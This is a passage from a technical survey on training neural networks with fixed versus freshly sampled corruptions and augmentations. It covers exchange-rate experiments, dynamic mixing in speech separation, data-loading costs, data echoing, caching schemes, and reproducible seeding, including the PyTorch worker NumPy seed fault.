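The row for flips is the easiest to understand because a flip has only two possible outcomes. With two random copies of each image, half of the images get both versions, and with four copies, seven eighths do. The exchange rate rises with this share. When Geiping and colleagues instead stored exactly one normal and one flipped copy of every image, the rate was 1.89, practically the same as with fresh flips. Fresh draws add nothing once the stored copies cover every possible outcome.

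Other augmentations have more outcomes and so need more copies. A random crop has 81 possible positions in this experiment, and four copies gave about 86% of the improvement that fresh crops gave over one copy. TrivialAug chooses among 14 kinds of change, most of them with an adjustable strength. Four copies gave only 36% of the improvement, and eight gave only a little more than half. Geiping and colleagues' conclusion that a few repetitions produce most of the benefit therefore fits flips and crops better than TrivialAug. Gaussian noise has far more outcomes than any of these, but it may not need more copies, since a network may learn much the same thing from two noise patterns of the same strength.

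In some rows, 32 stored copies beat fresh draws, but differences of about 0.1 in these rates probably don't mean much. The paper describes its blur as having a single fixed strength, so all the blurred copies of an image should be identical and the last row should be flat. Instead it falls from 0.76 to 0.62. Something besides the variety of draws seems to change with the number of copies, possibly the order of the images, because the program shuffles all the copies together and the same picture can then come up twice in quick succession.

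### One altered copy and CIFAR-10-C

Geiping and colleagues found that a single stored copy never helped on unaltered CINIC-10 images, but it sometimes helped when they tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, at severity 3 and averaged over its corruptions.

| Augmentation | 1 copy | 4 copies | 32 copies | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Random crops | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
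| Colour jitter | 17 | Off the scale | 3 | 163 |
| Changes of perspective | 34 | Off the scale | Off the scale | Off the scale |
| Blur | Off the scale | Off the scale | Off the scale | Off the scale |
| TrivialAug | Off the scale | Off the scale | Off the scale | Off the scale |

"Off the scale" means that the accuracy is above $b'$, the level $f_{\text{ref}}$ approaches as $x$ grows, so according to the fitted curve no number of extra clean images would match it. On corrupted images the curve levels off early, because more clean images do little to prepare a network for blur. The large finite numbers are also very rough, because where the curve is nearly flat, a tiny change in accuracy corresponds to a huge change in the number of images. This is presumably why the number for colour jitter jumps between 3 and 163.

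One stored TrivialAug copy of each image lowered the value of the data to 0.72 on clean images, but on corrupted images it helped more than any amount of extra clean data. The benefit on corrupted images makes sense because one copy per image still gives 48,000 separate draws across the dataset.

The result has two major limitations. First, several of the augmentations resemble corruptions in the test, most obviously blur and changes of contrast, so this was not a test on held-out corruptions. Flips and crops, which don't resemble them, made the networks less robust. Second, the results for one stored copy and for fresh draws are both beyond the measure's range for most of the useful augmentations, so they can't show whether fresh draws would have helped further. The experiment therefore shows only that going from no altered images to one stored copy can greatly improve robustness.

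### Gradient noise and flatness

Fresh draws might also help by making training more random. Geiping and colleagues measured how much the gradient varied between batches at the end of training on CIFAR-10. They also measured *flatness*, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data. They defined it as the average distance they could move a network's parameters in a random direction before its loss on unaltered images reached 1.

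| Augmentation | Versions of each image | Gradient noise | Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original only | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Flips and crops | Four fixed | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Flips and crops | Fresh | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| RandAug, flips and crops | Four fixed | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| RandAug, flips and crops | Fresh | 29.9 | 18.7 |
| TrivialAug, flips and crops | Four fixed | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| TrivialAug, flips and crops | Fresh | 31.3 | 20.1 |

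Fresh draws gave more gradient noise and a flatter solution than fixed ones for all three augmentations. When Geiping and colleagues put all four fixed versions of an image into the same batch, so that their gradients averaged out, gradient noise and flatness both fell further. With flips and crops, for instance, flatness dropped to 8.2.

But flatness can't fully explain why augmentation works. Training on four fixed versions made by flips and crops left the network slightly less flat than training with no augmentation. Yet in the exchange-rate experiment, four stored copies of that kind helped as much as having nearly three times the data. The two experiments used different datasets, so the comparison is somewhat rough. Still, the benefit of the first few copies seems to come mainly from training on more versions of each image. Extra gradient noise could explain at most part of the further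 benefit from fresh draws.

### Mixing voices afresh

Researchers have also compared fixed and fresh corruptions in speech separation, where a network receives a recording of two or three people talking at once and outputs each voice separately. For any one voice, the others act as the corruption. A standard dataset, such as WSJ0-2mix, contains a fixed list of mixtures, made by adding together clean recordings of single speakers. Under *dynamic mixing*, the program makes new mixtures from the clean recordings throughout training. A thousand recordings can form nearly half a million pairs.

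Zeghidour and Grangier (2020), in *Wavesplit*, and Subakan, Ravanelli and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is All You Need in Speech Separation*, each introduced a separation network and trained it on both fixed and fresh mixtures. The second network is called SepFormer. Wisdom, Tzinis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Sound Separation Using Mixture Invariant Training*, trained their baseline, a convolutional network, both ways. The scores measure in decibels (dB) how much clearer each voice is in the output than in the mixture. An extra 1 dB means about 21% less error energy.

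| Network | Training and test data | Fixed mixtures (dB) | Dynamic mixing (dB) | Gain (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavesplit | WSJ0-2mix | 21.0 | 22.2 | 1.2 |
| Wavesplit | WSJ0-3mix | 17.3 | 17.8 | 0.5 |
| Wavesplit | Libri2Mix, clean | 19.5 | 20.5 | 1.0 |
| Wavesplit | Libri2Mix, with background noise | 15.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Wavesplit | Libri3Mix, clean | 15.8 | 17.5 | 1.7 |
| SepFormer | WSJ0-2mix | 20.4 | 22.3 | 1.9 |
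| SepFormer | WSJ0-3mix | 17.6 | 19.5 | 1.9 |
| Baseline of Wisdom and colleagues | WSJ0-2mix | 15.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| Baseline of Wisdom and colleagues | WSJ0-2mix, with echoes | 8.7 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Baseline of Wisdom and colleagues | Libri2Mix | 15.8 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| Baseline of Wisdom and colleagues | Libri2Mix, with echoes | 11.2 | 11.3 | 0.1 |

SepFormer's 1.9 dB gain is the hardest to interpret. Besides using the new mixtures, Subakan and colleagues sped up or slowed down each voice by up to 5% and waited longer before lowering the learning rate. Some of the gain may come from those changes.

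Wisdom and colleagues found that sampling fresh mixtures gave gains of about 1 dB or more on WSJ0-2mix and no significant gain on Libri2Mix. They attribute the difference to the amount of training data, which is 30 hours of mixtures for WSJ0-2mix and 364 for Libri2Mix. This fits the theory, in which a fixed draw does less harm when the dataset is large. The Libri2Mix result also suggests that repetition alone isn't enough to make a fixed draw harmful, because their full training run would pass over the fixed mixtures roughly 400 times, judging from the batch size and clip length.

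However, Wavesplit doesn't fit this explanation very well. Dynamic mixing improved it by 1.0 dB on clean Libri2Mix, almost as much as on the far smaller WSJ0-2mix, and with three speakers the gain was greater on the larger dataset. One possible reason is that Zeghidour and Grangier also changed the loudness of each voice at random when they made new mixtures. This may have produced a wider range of mixtures than the fixed dataset contains, which could help however large that dataset is. Wavesplit also learns to tell its training speakers apart, so it may benefit in its own way from training on new combinations of them. Whatever the reason, fresh draws can still help when the fixed dataset is ten times as large.

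### Fresh noise and memorised pictures

Fresh draws stop a network from memorising particular noise patterns, but it can still memorise the underlying images. Ford and colleagues trained a large image network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They added new Gaussian noise to every image in every batch and also used random flips, shifts and crops. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, the network classified 99.9% of the training images correctly, but only 77.5% of the test images with the same kind of noise.

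Almost none of this 22-point gap can come from memorised noise, because the noise never repeated. The network must have learned to recognise the training pictures through the noise. This is easier than it sounds because each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If two pictures differ by just 0.1 in each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between them is $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. To make one look more like the other, the noise would have to move it more than half of that distance towards the other. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.15, so this would take a shift of more than 18 standard deviations. A network that has memorised both pictures could therefore tell them apart under practically any draw, but to classify a new picture of a dog it would still need to have learned what dogs look like in noise.

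Ford and colleagues didn't train a matching network on stored noise, so their result can't show how much fresh noise helped. It does show that a large gap between training and test accuracy can remain with fresh noise. Closing that gap would probably take more pictures, or augmentations that change the pictures more than noise does.

### When to expect a large difference

The largest gap in these experiments, 18 points, appeared when a network trained on one stored mask per image for 100 epochs, with no other random variation in its inputs. Ten stored draws, random cropping or a much larger dataset can each remove most of such a gap. Fresh draws therefore seem likely to matter a lot when K is 1, the dataset is small for the network, and the rest of the pipeline is fixed. Outside those conditions, a gain of a point or less is a better guess, though Wavesplit shows that this guess can be wrong.

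A researcher who already has a network trained on stored corruptions can also check directly for memorised draws by measuring its accuracy on the stored training inputs, on the same training pictures with new draws, and on test pictures with new draws. Suppose these accuracies are 99%, 85% and 75%. Fresh sampling would prevent the 14-point drop from 99% to 85%, which comes from memorised draws, but not the 10-point drop from 85% to 75%, which comes from memorised pictures. Test accuracy won't necessarily rise by 14 points, or even by much, because some of the 14-point gap may close only through lower accuracy on the stored inputs. But if new draws barely change the accuracy on the training pictures, the network has memorised little of the stored noise, and switching to fresh draws will probably not help much.

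## The cost of fresh corruptions, and schemes that reuse them

The program has to compute fresh corruptions while the network trains, and in some pipelines this makes training several times slower.

### One photograph on its way to the network

Suppose a network is training on ImageNet with added noise. The program reads each photograph's JPEG file, decodes it into pixel values, cuts out a 224 by 224 crop, and adds noise. It groups 256 of these noisy crops into a batch and copies the batch to the GPU, the chip that runs the network. The GPU computes the gradient and updates the parameters. The CPU, the computer's ordinary processor, usually does everything before the copy.

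The CPU prepares the next batch while the GPU trains on the current one, so generating the noise adds training time only if the GPU has to wait for the next batch.

Iglovikov (2026), in *From JPEG to CUDA Batch*, measured how fast images can be prepared on a machine with one NVIDIA L4 GPU and 16 virtual CPU cores. In one example, a network processes a batch of 256 images in 55 milliseconds (ms), or about 4,650 images a second. On the CPU, the widely used TorchVision library delivered 4,217 cropped images a second, but only 1,236 when it also added Gaussian noise. At the slower rate, a batch takes 207 ms to prepare, so the GPU is idle 73% of the time. Ninety epochs on ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs would take about 26 hours, compared with 7 if the GPU never had to wait for images.

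Such stalls happen in practice. Desai, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Preparation Meets Opportunity*, profiled three servers whose GPUs could take in 4,550, 9,989 and 14,301 images a second, while their CPUs could decode and augment only 2,132, 3,432 and 9,783. Even with decoding done beforehand, augmentation alone was slower than the GPUs on all three. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) reports GPUs that were busy only 12% of the time. Moving the transformations and caching data on local disks raised this to over 60% and cut training time from 22 hours to 3.

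But many pipelines have no such problem. Jain, Gupta and Garg (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data-Loading Bottlenecks (and Non-Bottlenecks) in Robotic Imitation Learning*, timed the training of networks that control robot arms. In standard set-ups, the time the GPU spent waiting for data was only 1.0% to 3.5% of the time it spent on updates. Random crops and colour changes added at most 0.3 percentage points. These networks need far more computation per image than the one in Iglovikov's example, and each update took 168 to 368 ms on batches of 8 to 64. The one serious stall came from a video decoder that had to search through each file for the right frame. It raised waiting time to 488% of update time and training time from 5.8 minutes to 32.2.

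Jain and colleagues recommend measuring this ratio before trying to speed anything up. They argue that if it is below about 5%, even a perfect data loader would save no more time than the normal variation between runs. *DataHelix* (2026) points out that preparation time varies a lot from sample to sample when the inputs are a mixture of text, images and video. An average over a few batches could then be misleading.

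### The storage that K copies need

Corrupted images can also be generated in advance and stored. At 150,528 bytes per uncompressed crop, one copy of 1.3 million photographs takes about 196 GB, compared with 142 GB for the original JPEG files. Ten copies take about 2 TB, and 90 copies, one for each epoch, take nearly 18 TB. Each copy can have a different corruption family and severity, so a training set doesn't need the 75 versions of every photograph that ImageNet-C has. Storing each colour value as a 32-bit number, ready for the network, makes the corrupted copies four times as large.

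Compression doesn't help much. JPEG changes the noise, which is why Ford and colleagues' network lost 47 points. A lossless format preserves the noise but can't shrink it much, because random numbers have no pattern to exploit. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of about 20 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Encoding each noise value takes at least $\log_2(20.4\sqrt{2\pi e}) \approx 6.4$ bits on average, so apart from clipped pixels, a lossless format can save at most a fifth of the original 8 bits.

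Masking needs much less storage, because the program can store the mask instead of the masked image. A mask over a 14 by 14 grid of patches takes 196 bits, so ten masks for each of the 1.3 million photographs take about 0.3 GB.

In the earlier example, making one noisy copy of the dataset would take about 18 minutes, and ten would take 3 hours. Training on them for 90 epochs would take another 7 hours, for a total of 10 hours instead of 26. But this works only if the disk can deliver 4,650 uncompressed images, or 700 MB, a second. The remote storage in Desai and colleagues' three set-ups delivered 250 to 500 MB a second. At 250 MB a second, only about 1,660 images would arrive each second, which is not much faster than adding fresh noise with the slow code.

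A simple way to organise K copies is to store K complete datasets and switch to the next one at each epoch. *AugMask* (2026) tests this on tables with missing entries, where the values that fill the gaps are random.

### Noise and echoes in speaker recognition

Researchers who train networks to recognise speakers have long added noise and reverberation (the echo of a room) to their recordings. The usual recipe, from the speech toolkit Kaldi, saves the altered recordings to disk. In *The SpeakIn System for VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challange 2021*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) made four extra copies of each of 3,276,027 recordings this way, bringing the total to 16,380,135.

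Kwon, Heo and colleagues (2020), in *The ins and outs of speaker recognition*, moved both corruptions into the data loader, the part of the program that prepares batches. The loader adds noise from a stored collection or applies the simulated echo of a small or medium-sized room. Altered copies of the speech no longer have to be stored, and the network gets new combinations at every epoch. The noise clips and room echoes are still on disk, so each draw mainly involves picking one and combining it with the speech. Kwon and colleagues left out changes of tempo, which took a lot of computation and had improved accuracy only marginally in earlier work.

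Zhao and colleagues trained one of their nine networks with fresh noise and reverberation but stored the speed-changed recordings, which triple the dataset, on disk. That network made slightly more errors than its counterpart trained on stored copies. They had also changed other settings and were still working on the method, so the result is only weak evidence against fresh corruptions.

### Data echoing

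If the GPU has to wait anyway, it can train again on data it already has. Choi, Passos and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Neural Network Training with Data Echoing*, add a stage to the pipeline that passes on every item $e$ times. Let $t_{\text{upstream}}$ be the time that everything before this stage takes per batch, and $t_{\text{downstream}}$ the time that everything after it takes. Because the two parts run in parallel, one upstream step and $e$ downstream steps together take

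$$\max(t_{\text{upstream}},\; e\, t_{\text{downstream}})$$

Suppose a batch takes 200 ms to prepare and 100 ms to train on. Without echoing, the GPU is idle half the time. If each batch is used twice ($e = 2$), the GPU makes two updates in the same 200 ms, so the second update adds no time. With $e = 3$, the three updates take 300 ms, and the CPU waits for the GPU. In general, the extra updates add no time per batch as long as $e \le R$, where $R = t_{\text{upstream}}/t_{\text{downstream}}$ is the ratio of preparation time to training time.

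Free updates are useful only if the network still learns from repeated data. Choi and colleagues therefore counted how many examples the program read from disk before the network reached a target score. They tried $e = 2$ on two language tasks, two image classification tasks and one object detection task, tuning the training settings separately each time. Echoing reduced the number of reads in every case except when they repeated whole batches for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where it stayed about the same. Repeating examples before augmentation took fewer reads than repeating them after it, presumably because each repeat then got its own random crop, flip and, in some tasks, colour change.

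The best place for the echo depends on which stage is slow. An echo before the corruption reuses only the clean photograph, so every update still uses a fresh corruption, but this saves only the time spent reading and decoding. If adding noise is the slow part, the echo has to come after it, and the network trains on the same noisy image $e$ times. Unlike one of K fixed copies, that image isn't reused in later epochs, so the network probably has less opportunity to memorise it.

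The largest speed-up that Choi and colleagues measured was 3.25-fold, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to 75% accuracy. They streamed the photographs from cloud storage, which made the upstream part of the training pipeline take about six times as long as the downstream part, and they repeated each example five times before augmentation. The speed-up was less than fivefold mainly because a repeated photograph helps training less than a new one, so the network needed about 1.5 times as many updates as it would have without repetition.

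Raising $e$ eventually stops helping. For one language model, the most useful value was between 4 and 8 with batches of 1,024 examples and above 16 with batches of 4,096. These experiments all measured performance on ordinary test data, so it remains unclear how repeating a draw affects robustness to corruption.

### Replacing a few stored copies at a time

In *LOBSTgER-enhance*, corrupting photographs during training was too slow, and the network memorised a fixed set of stored corruptions. Mentzelopoulos and Ellenbogen therefore stored one corrupted version of each training photograph and, every 10 epochs, redrew the corruption for a random 10% of them.

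Training ran for 15,000 epochs, with 1,500 refreshes. Each refresh had a one in ten chance of including a given photograph, so the network trained on about 150 corrupted versions of it, compared with 1 for a fixed set and 15,000 for fresh corruption every epoch. The program therefore generated about 1% of the corruptions that fresh draws would have required.

A draw lasted 100 epochs on average, but because the photographs to refresh were chosen at random, about 4% of draws lasted more than 300. Refreshing the photographs in rotation would make every draw last exactly 100 epochs for the same amount of work.

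Storing 150 fixed copies would have given the network the same number of draws but taken 150 times the space. Each fixed copy would also have come back throughout training, whereas a refreshed copy is never used again after it is replaced. A network could memorise a draw within 100 epochs and forget it once the draw is gone. Mentzelopoulos and Ellenbogen say that the compromise worked well, but they report no measured comparison of the three methods, so we don't know how much of the benefit of fresh draws it kept.

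### Caching partly augmented samples

Augmentation often has several steps, and a program can store the results of the slow ones and repeat only the fast ones. *Refurbish Your Training Data* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents Revamper, a data loader that reuses partly augmented images and applies a fresh final augmentation each time. This made training 1.03 to 2.04 times as fast at comparable accuracy. In a ResNet-50 example from Park's blog post about Revamper, *Refurbish Your Training Data for Faster Deep Neural Network Training*, the CPU kept up with the GPU when there were no random distortions, but adding more layers of them slowed training markedly.

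This approach has a weakness when the stored step is noise and the fresh step is a crop. Cropping a noisy photograph moves the noise with the picture, so the same specks always fall on the same part of the dog and the network can still learn them. If the program crops first and then adds a stored noise pattern, the specks fall on a different part of the dog each time. Adding a stored pattern is also fast, so storing a collection of noise patterns, like the collection of noise clips in speaker recognition, may work better than storing noisy photographs.

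Several networks can also share fresh draws. *tf.data* (2021), on TensorFlow's data-loading library, generally advises against caching the results of random transformations. Desai and colleagues' system, Seneca, caches them but deletes each one after every network training at that time has used it once. The networks share the computation, and none trains on the same draw twice. With 12 training jobs, at most two running at a time, Seneca cut the total time by about 45% compared with the standard PyTorch loader.

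Much of that gain probably came from caching decoded images, which took 81% of the cache in that set-up and are safe to reuse because decoding involves no randomness. For ImageNet-22K, a 1.4 TB dataset, Seneca's best plan on every server was to cache only the original JPEG files, because processed images are much larger and far fewer would have fitted.

### Corrupting images on the GPU

A program can also copy the clean batch to the GPU and corrupt it there. Iglovikov compared several libraries on the same machine. The table gives images per second for the whole pipeline, ending when a batch is ready for the network. Every measurement includes a random crop.

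| Corruption | TorchVision, CPU | TorchVision, GPU | Kornia, CPU | Kornia, GPU | AlbumentationsX, CPU | DALI, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,217 | 4,353 | 2,431 | 2,393 | 4,476 | 5,042 |
| Gaussian noise | 1,236 | 4,403 | 1,895 | 2,408 | 3,344 | 5,024 |
| Gaussian blur | 2,204 | 2,918 | 1,311 | 2,462 | 4,434 | 4,999 |
| JPEG compression | 3,404 | 2,428 | 680 | 2,431 | 4,036 | 5,052 |
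| Elastic distortion | 231 | 22 | 826 | 2,325 | 3,010 | Not measured |

With DALI, NVIDIA's data-loading library, adding fresh noise makes practically no difference to the speed. The bottleneck is reading and decoding the JPEG files. Stored corrupted JPEGs would also have to be read and decoded, so using them would save no time.

The GPU isn't always faster, however. TorchVision's elastic distortion is ten times slower there than on the CPU. Simply switching to another CPU library can also solve much of the problem, since AlbumentationsX adds noise 2.7 times as fast as TorchVision does. (Iglovikov maintains AlbumentationsX, although DALI beat it on all 51 operations that both libraries ran.)

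These speeds were measured with the pipelines running alone. During training, corruption on the GPU competes with the network for computing power and memory. DALI's typical peak GPU memory use was 1,872 MiB, compared with 404 MiB for AlbumentationsX. The GPU libraries Kornia and TorchVision also lack ready-made versions of five ImageNet-C corruptions: shot noise, defocus blur, glass blur, zoom blur and fog.

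### Choosing K or a refresh rate

The first step is to measure the ratio of waiting time to update time with fresh draws. If it is below about 5%, fresh draws add almost no time and there is no reason to reuse them. If it is higher and reading or decoding is the slow stage, echoing before the corruption still gives each repeat a fresh draw. When the stages overlap fully, $R$ is 1 plus the measured ratio, so a ratio of 200% allows $e = 3$ without adding time.

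If the corruption itself is the slow stage, and neither a faster library nor the GPU solves the problem, a partial refresh can use whatever CPU time is available. Let $t_{\text{fresh}}$ be the time needed to prepare a freshly corrupted batch, $t_{\text{stored}}$ the time needed to load a stored one, and $t_{\text{update}}$ the time the GPU needs for an update. The share of images that the program can redraw in each epoch without delaying the GPU is about

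$$\frac{t_{\text{update}} - t_{\text{stored}}}{t_{\text{fresh}} - t_{\text{stored}}}$$

In the example with TorchVision's noise, $t_{\text{fresh}}$ is 207 ms and $t_{\text{update}}$ is 55 ms. If a fast disk loads a stored batch in 20 ms, the share is 35/187, or about 19%. Over 90 epochs, each photograph would get about 18 draws while taking up the space of one copy, 196 GB. Storing 18 fixed copies would take 3.5 TB. (The formula ignores the time needed to write the new images to disk.)

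Fixed copies make more sense when many networks will train on the same data. Twenty training runs of 90 epochs with fresh draws would corrupt the dataset 1,800 times, while ten stored copies require only ten passes, however many networks use them. Free disk space limits K, the number of copies, and 2 TB has room for ten copies of ImageNet. Ten is a reasonable target because it gave most of the benefit of fresh draws in the masking experiments, though augmentations as varied as TrivialAug may need more. If only one or two copies fit, refreshing them is probably better than keeping them fixed.

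## Seeding: random corruptions that can be reproduced

Ten stored copies of ImageNet take up 2 TB, but a program can repeat random draws without storing them. It uses a *pseudorandom generator*, which starts from a seed and updates an internal state $s$ by a fixed rule, $s_{n+1} = f(s_n)$. The generator computes each output from the current state. The numbers look random, but the same seed always produces the same sequence.

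### One seed for the whole program

The easiest method is to set one seed when the program starts and let every random operation take the next numbers in the sequence. If each colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph takes one number, the first photograph gets numbers 1 to 150,528 and the second gets the next 150,528. The noise on a photograph then depends on how many numbers the program has already used. If someone adds a random flip, which takes one more number per photograph, the noise changes. If the photographs load in a different order, the same noise goes to different photographs.

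Data loaders make this worse because they often run several worker processes, each with its own generator, and hand them batches in turn. Suppose the batch size is 2. With two workers, the sixth photograph is the fourth one that worker A handles. With four workers, it is the second one that worker C handles, so it gets different noise. With two workers and a batch size of 4, it goes to worker B. The documentation for Albumentations, an image augmentation library, warns that a run with one worker and a run with four can each be reproducible and still produce different augmentations.

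In the forum thread *Large differences in training runs depending on worker number*, a user of PyTorch, the most common library for training networks, reports that one script gave very different results with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers. The user had not seeded the workers and seems to have run each setting once, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the differences.

A shared generator also makes parallel computing harder. If two otherwise unrelated functions draw numbers from the same generator, they must run in a fixed order for the results to be reproducible, according to the design notes for JAX, Google's library for numerical computing.

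### A key for every draw

It is sturdier to give each draw a seed of its own, computed from what the draw is for. Let $m$ be a master seed, $i$ the example's identifier, $f$ the corruption family, $s$ from here on the severity, and $r$ the draw number. Then

$$k = H(m, i, f, s, r), \qquad \omega = G(k)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number of fixed size, and $G$ is a generator that starts from the key $k$. The program does the following for each corrupted image:

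1. Write the five items in a fixed format, such as "7, dog-0042, gaussian_noise, 3, 1".
2. Compute a cryptographic hash of that text and keep 128 bits of it as the key.
3. Start a new generator from the key.
4. Generate the corruption with that generator alone, then discard the generator.

The noise on dog-0042 now depends only on those five items. Adding fog to the benchmark doesn't change that noise, and a laboratory can regenerate this image without processing any others. The identifier should be stable. A file name works, but a position in a list would shift if someone deleted a damaged file.

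In *SeedSequence.spawn()*, a message to the NumPy mailing list, Kern (2021) gives nearly the same recipe for parallel simulations. He advises against Python's built-in hash function, which isn't designed to guarantee different values for different inputs. Its values can also change between runs, as with the masks in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*.

Adding the numbers together instead of hashing them is unsafe, according to NumPy's *Parallel Random Number Generation*. If a researcher numbers 10,000 images from 0 to 9,999 and seeds each one with the master seed plus its image number, runs with master seeds 100 and 101 will share 9,999 of their 10,000 seeds, with each shared noise pattern moved over by one image. Each image still gets new noise in the second run, so the harm to an average score might be small, but hashing avoids the problem with no extra effort.

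With 128-bit keys, accidental repeats are not a concern. By NumPy's estimate, the probability of any repeat among $n$ keys is at most about $n^2 \times 2^{-128}$. Training for 90 epochs on 1.3 million photographs uses 117 million keys, so the probability is about 4 in $10^{23}$. With 32-bit keys, the chance of a repeat among 50,000 test images would be roughly one in four, though one repeated noise pattern would hardly matter.

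A reasonable alternative is to leave the severity out of the key, so that each image gets the same random numbers at all five severities. This makes comparisons between severities more precise, but an average over the severities then contains fewer independent draws.

### Epochs and test runs

The program adds the epoch to the key when training under a dynamic protocol and leaves it out when testing. Suppose it trains on dog-0042 for two epochs, then tests on the same photograph twice to check for memorised noise. The master seed, family, severity and draw number stay the same throughout.

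| Occasion | Epoch in the key | Noise pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Training, epoch 1 | 1 | A |
| Training, epoch 2 | 2 | B |
| Epoch 1 again, when another laboratory repeats the training | 1 | A |
| First test run | None | C |
| Second test run | None | C |

According to Albumentations, a seeded pipeline still samples a new augmentation at every call. If the program seeded an ordinary random pipeline once and did not reset the seed, the second test run would therefore get different noise from the first. A researcher who wants five test draws per image can use draw numbers 1 to 5.

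The epoch number also has to reach the workers. Some loaders keep their workers running between epochs, and each worker has its own copy of the dataset object, so changing the epoch number in the main program doesn't update those copies. Every epoch would then repeat the noise of the first, and the training would unintentionally be fully static. Albumentations recommends sending the epoch number with each request for an image.

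Seeds can also reproduce the effect of K fixed copies. If the program leaves the epoch out of the seed and cycles the draw number from 1 to K, each photograph gets the same K draws throughout training. This saves disk space but no computing time, because the program still generates the noise at every use.

### Counter-based and splittable generators

Keyed seeding needs many separate random sequences, and ordinary generators are poorly suited to producing them. The popular Mersenne Twister has a state of about 2.5 kB. Setting up that state once per photograph takes little computation compared with generating 150,528 numbers, but on a GPU thousands of threads may each need their own state.

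Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, in *Parallel Random Numbers* (2011), replaced the chain of states with a direct formula:

$$x_n = b_k(n)$$

Here $b_k$ is a scrambling function chosen by the key $k$, and $n$ is a counter. This kind of generator, called *counter-based*, computes the 100,000th number directly, while an ordinary generator normally has to work through 99,999 steps first. If $k$ is the key for dog-0042 and $n$ is the position of a colour value, a GPU can generate the noise values for the whole photograph in parallel and in any order.

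Ciphers already provided good scrambling functions. Salmon and colleagues simplified a cipher called Threefish into the generator Threefry, and designed a new generator, Philox, around integer multiplication. Both passed a demanding set of statistical tests, and Philox was faster on a GPU than NVIDIA's own random-number library. They had first used the approach to simulate molecules, and they recommend deriving keys from parts of the problem, such as a particle's number, instead of from the processor that handles it. The random numbers then stay the same regardless of how many processors share the work.

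A *splittable* generator can also make new keys from old ones. In the JAX design notes, splitting a key $k$ gives two new keys, $h(k, 0)$ and $h(k, 1)$, where $h$ is a hash function based on Threefry. Drawing $n$ random numbers gives $h(k, 1), \dots, h(k, n)$. The JAX documentation describes a related function that folds any whole number into a key. A program can therefore start from the master seed and fold in numbers for the image, family, severity, draw and epoch in turn.

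However, the programmer has to keep track of the keys. Drawing from a key doesn't change it, so reusing it gives the same numbers again, without any warning. In the design notes' scheme, the second new key is also the first random number, so a program shouldn't both split a key and draw from it. JAX's *JEP 28845* acknowledges that new users often have trouble with explicit keys, and explores an optional generator that tracks its own state.

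### Workers that shared a random state

For years, many PyTorch programs that were supposed to draw fresh augmentations kept reusing the same ones. On Linux, the data loader normally started its workers by *forking*, which copies the main program's memory, including the state of NumPy's random number generator. PyTorch gave each worker a new seed for its own generator and for Python's, but not for NumPy's. The workers therefore all drew the same sequence of random numbers from NumPy. By default, the workers also shut down after each epoch, and the next epoch's workers copied the same state again unless the main program had used NumPy's generator in the meantime.

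The PyTorch 1.9 release notes show the fault and its fix with two workers that each draw one random number per item.

| Item | Worker | Version 1.8.1, epoch 1 | Version 1.8.1, epoch 2 | Version 1.9, epoch 1 | Version 1.9, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 340 | 340 | 8715 | 1374 |
| 2 | A | 7512 | 7512 | 5555 | 996 |
| 3 | B | 340 | 340 | 6379 | 143 |
| 4 | B | 7512 | 7512 | 1432 | 3507 |

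The harm this did probably depended on whether the program shuffled its images. A program that trained on 50,000 images for 90 epochs with four workers would have used 12,500 noise patterns instead of 4.5 million. Without shuffling, each image would have got the same noise in every epoch, which is exactly K = 1. A user describes this happening with random crops in *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?*. With shuffling, each image would usually have got a different one of the 12,500 patterns in each epoch, so the network could hardly have learned to recognise a photograph by its noise.

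Tanel Pärnamaa searched public code for this fault and found it in the vast majority of the projects he analysed, according to *the quest for prng*, a blog post from the discussion that followed in April 2021. His figure was over 95%, but it doesn't apply to all PyTorch projects, because he counted only those that defined their own dataset, used NumPy's generator with several workers, and were simple enough to analyse automatically. His examples included PyTorch's own tutorial and an OpenAI project that added Gaussian noise to images.

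*the quest for prng* argues that the behaviour was a feature, not a bug. PyTorch had at least documented it in an FAQ entry, which a reply in the forum thread *Does __getitem__ of dataloader reset random seed?* links to. Evidently, most users still didn't correct for it.

Since PyTorch 1.9, released on June 15, 2021, each worker has set its own NumPy seed by default (PyTorch, 2021). The source file, *worker.py*, computes that seed with a hash. NumPy's older generator and Python's use the same algorithm, so they could have produced matching sequences if given the same seed.

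The repair covers only NumPy's global generator. Newer NumPy code often creates separate generator objects, which need their own seeds, as PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) notes. If a dataset creates one before the workers fork, every worker gets an identical copy and the old fault returns. A simple check is to record the first random number for each image over two epochs, with the usual number of workers, and look for repeats. If the fault goes unnoticed, a study comparing fixed with fresh noise could underestimate the benefit of fresh noise.

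### What a seed does not fix

A seed reproduces a random draw only if the software generates the same numbers from it. NumPy once guaranteed identical random numbers in every version, but Kern (2018), in *NEP 19 — Random number generator policy*, proposed relaxing this, partly because it blocked faster and more accurate algorithms. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* now guarantees the same sequence only for the same build, in the same environment, on the same machine. Even requesting five numbers at once may give different results from requesting one number five times. In January 2025, JAX version 0.5.0 changed the values that its keys produce, and JAX's developers promise stability "in distribution, not in value".

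A benchmark's makers can reduce this risk by publishing their own code to turn the raw output of NumPy's basic generators into, for example, normally distributed numbers. NumPy's guarantees are stronger for that raw output than for the functions that convert it. The makers could also use NumPy's older interface, which its developers have promised not to change even to fix errors.

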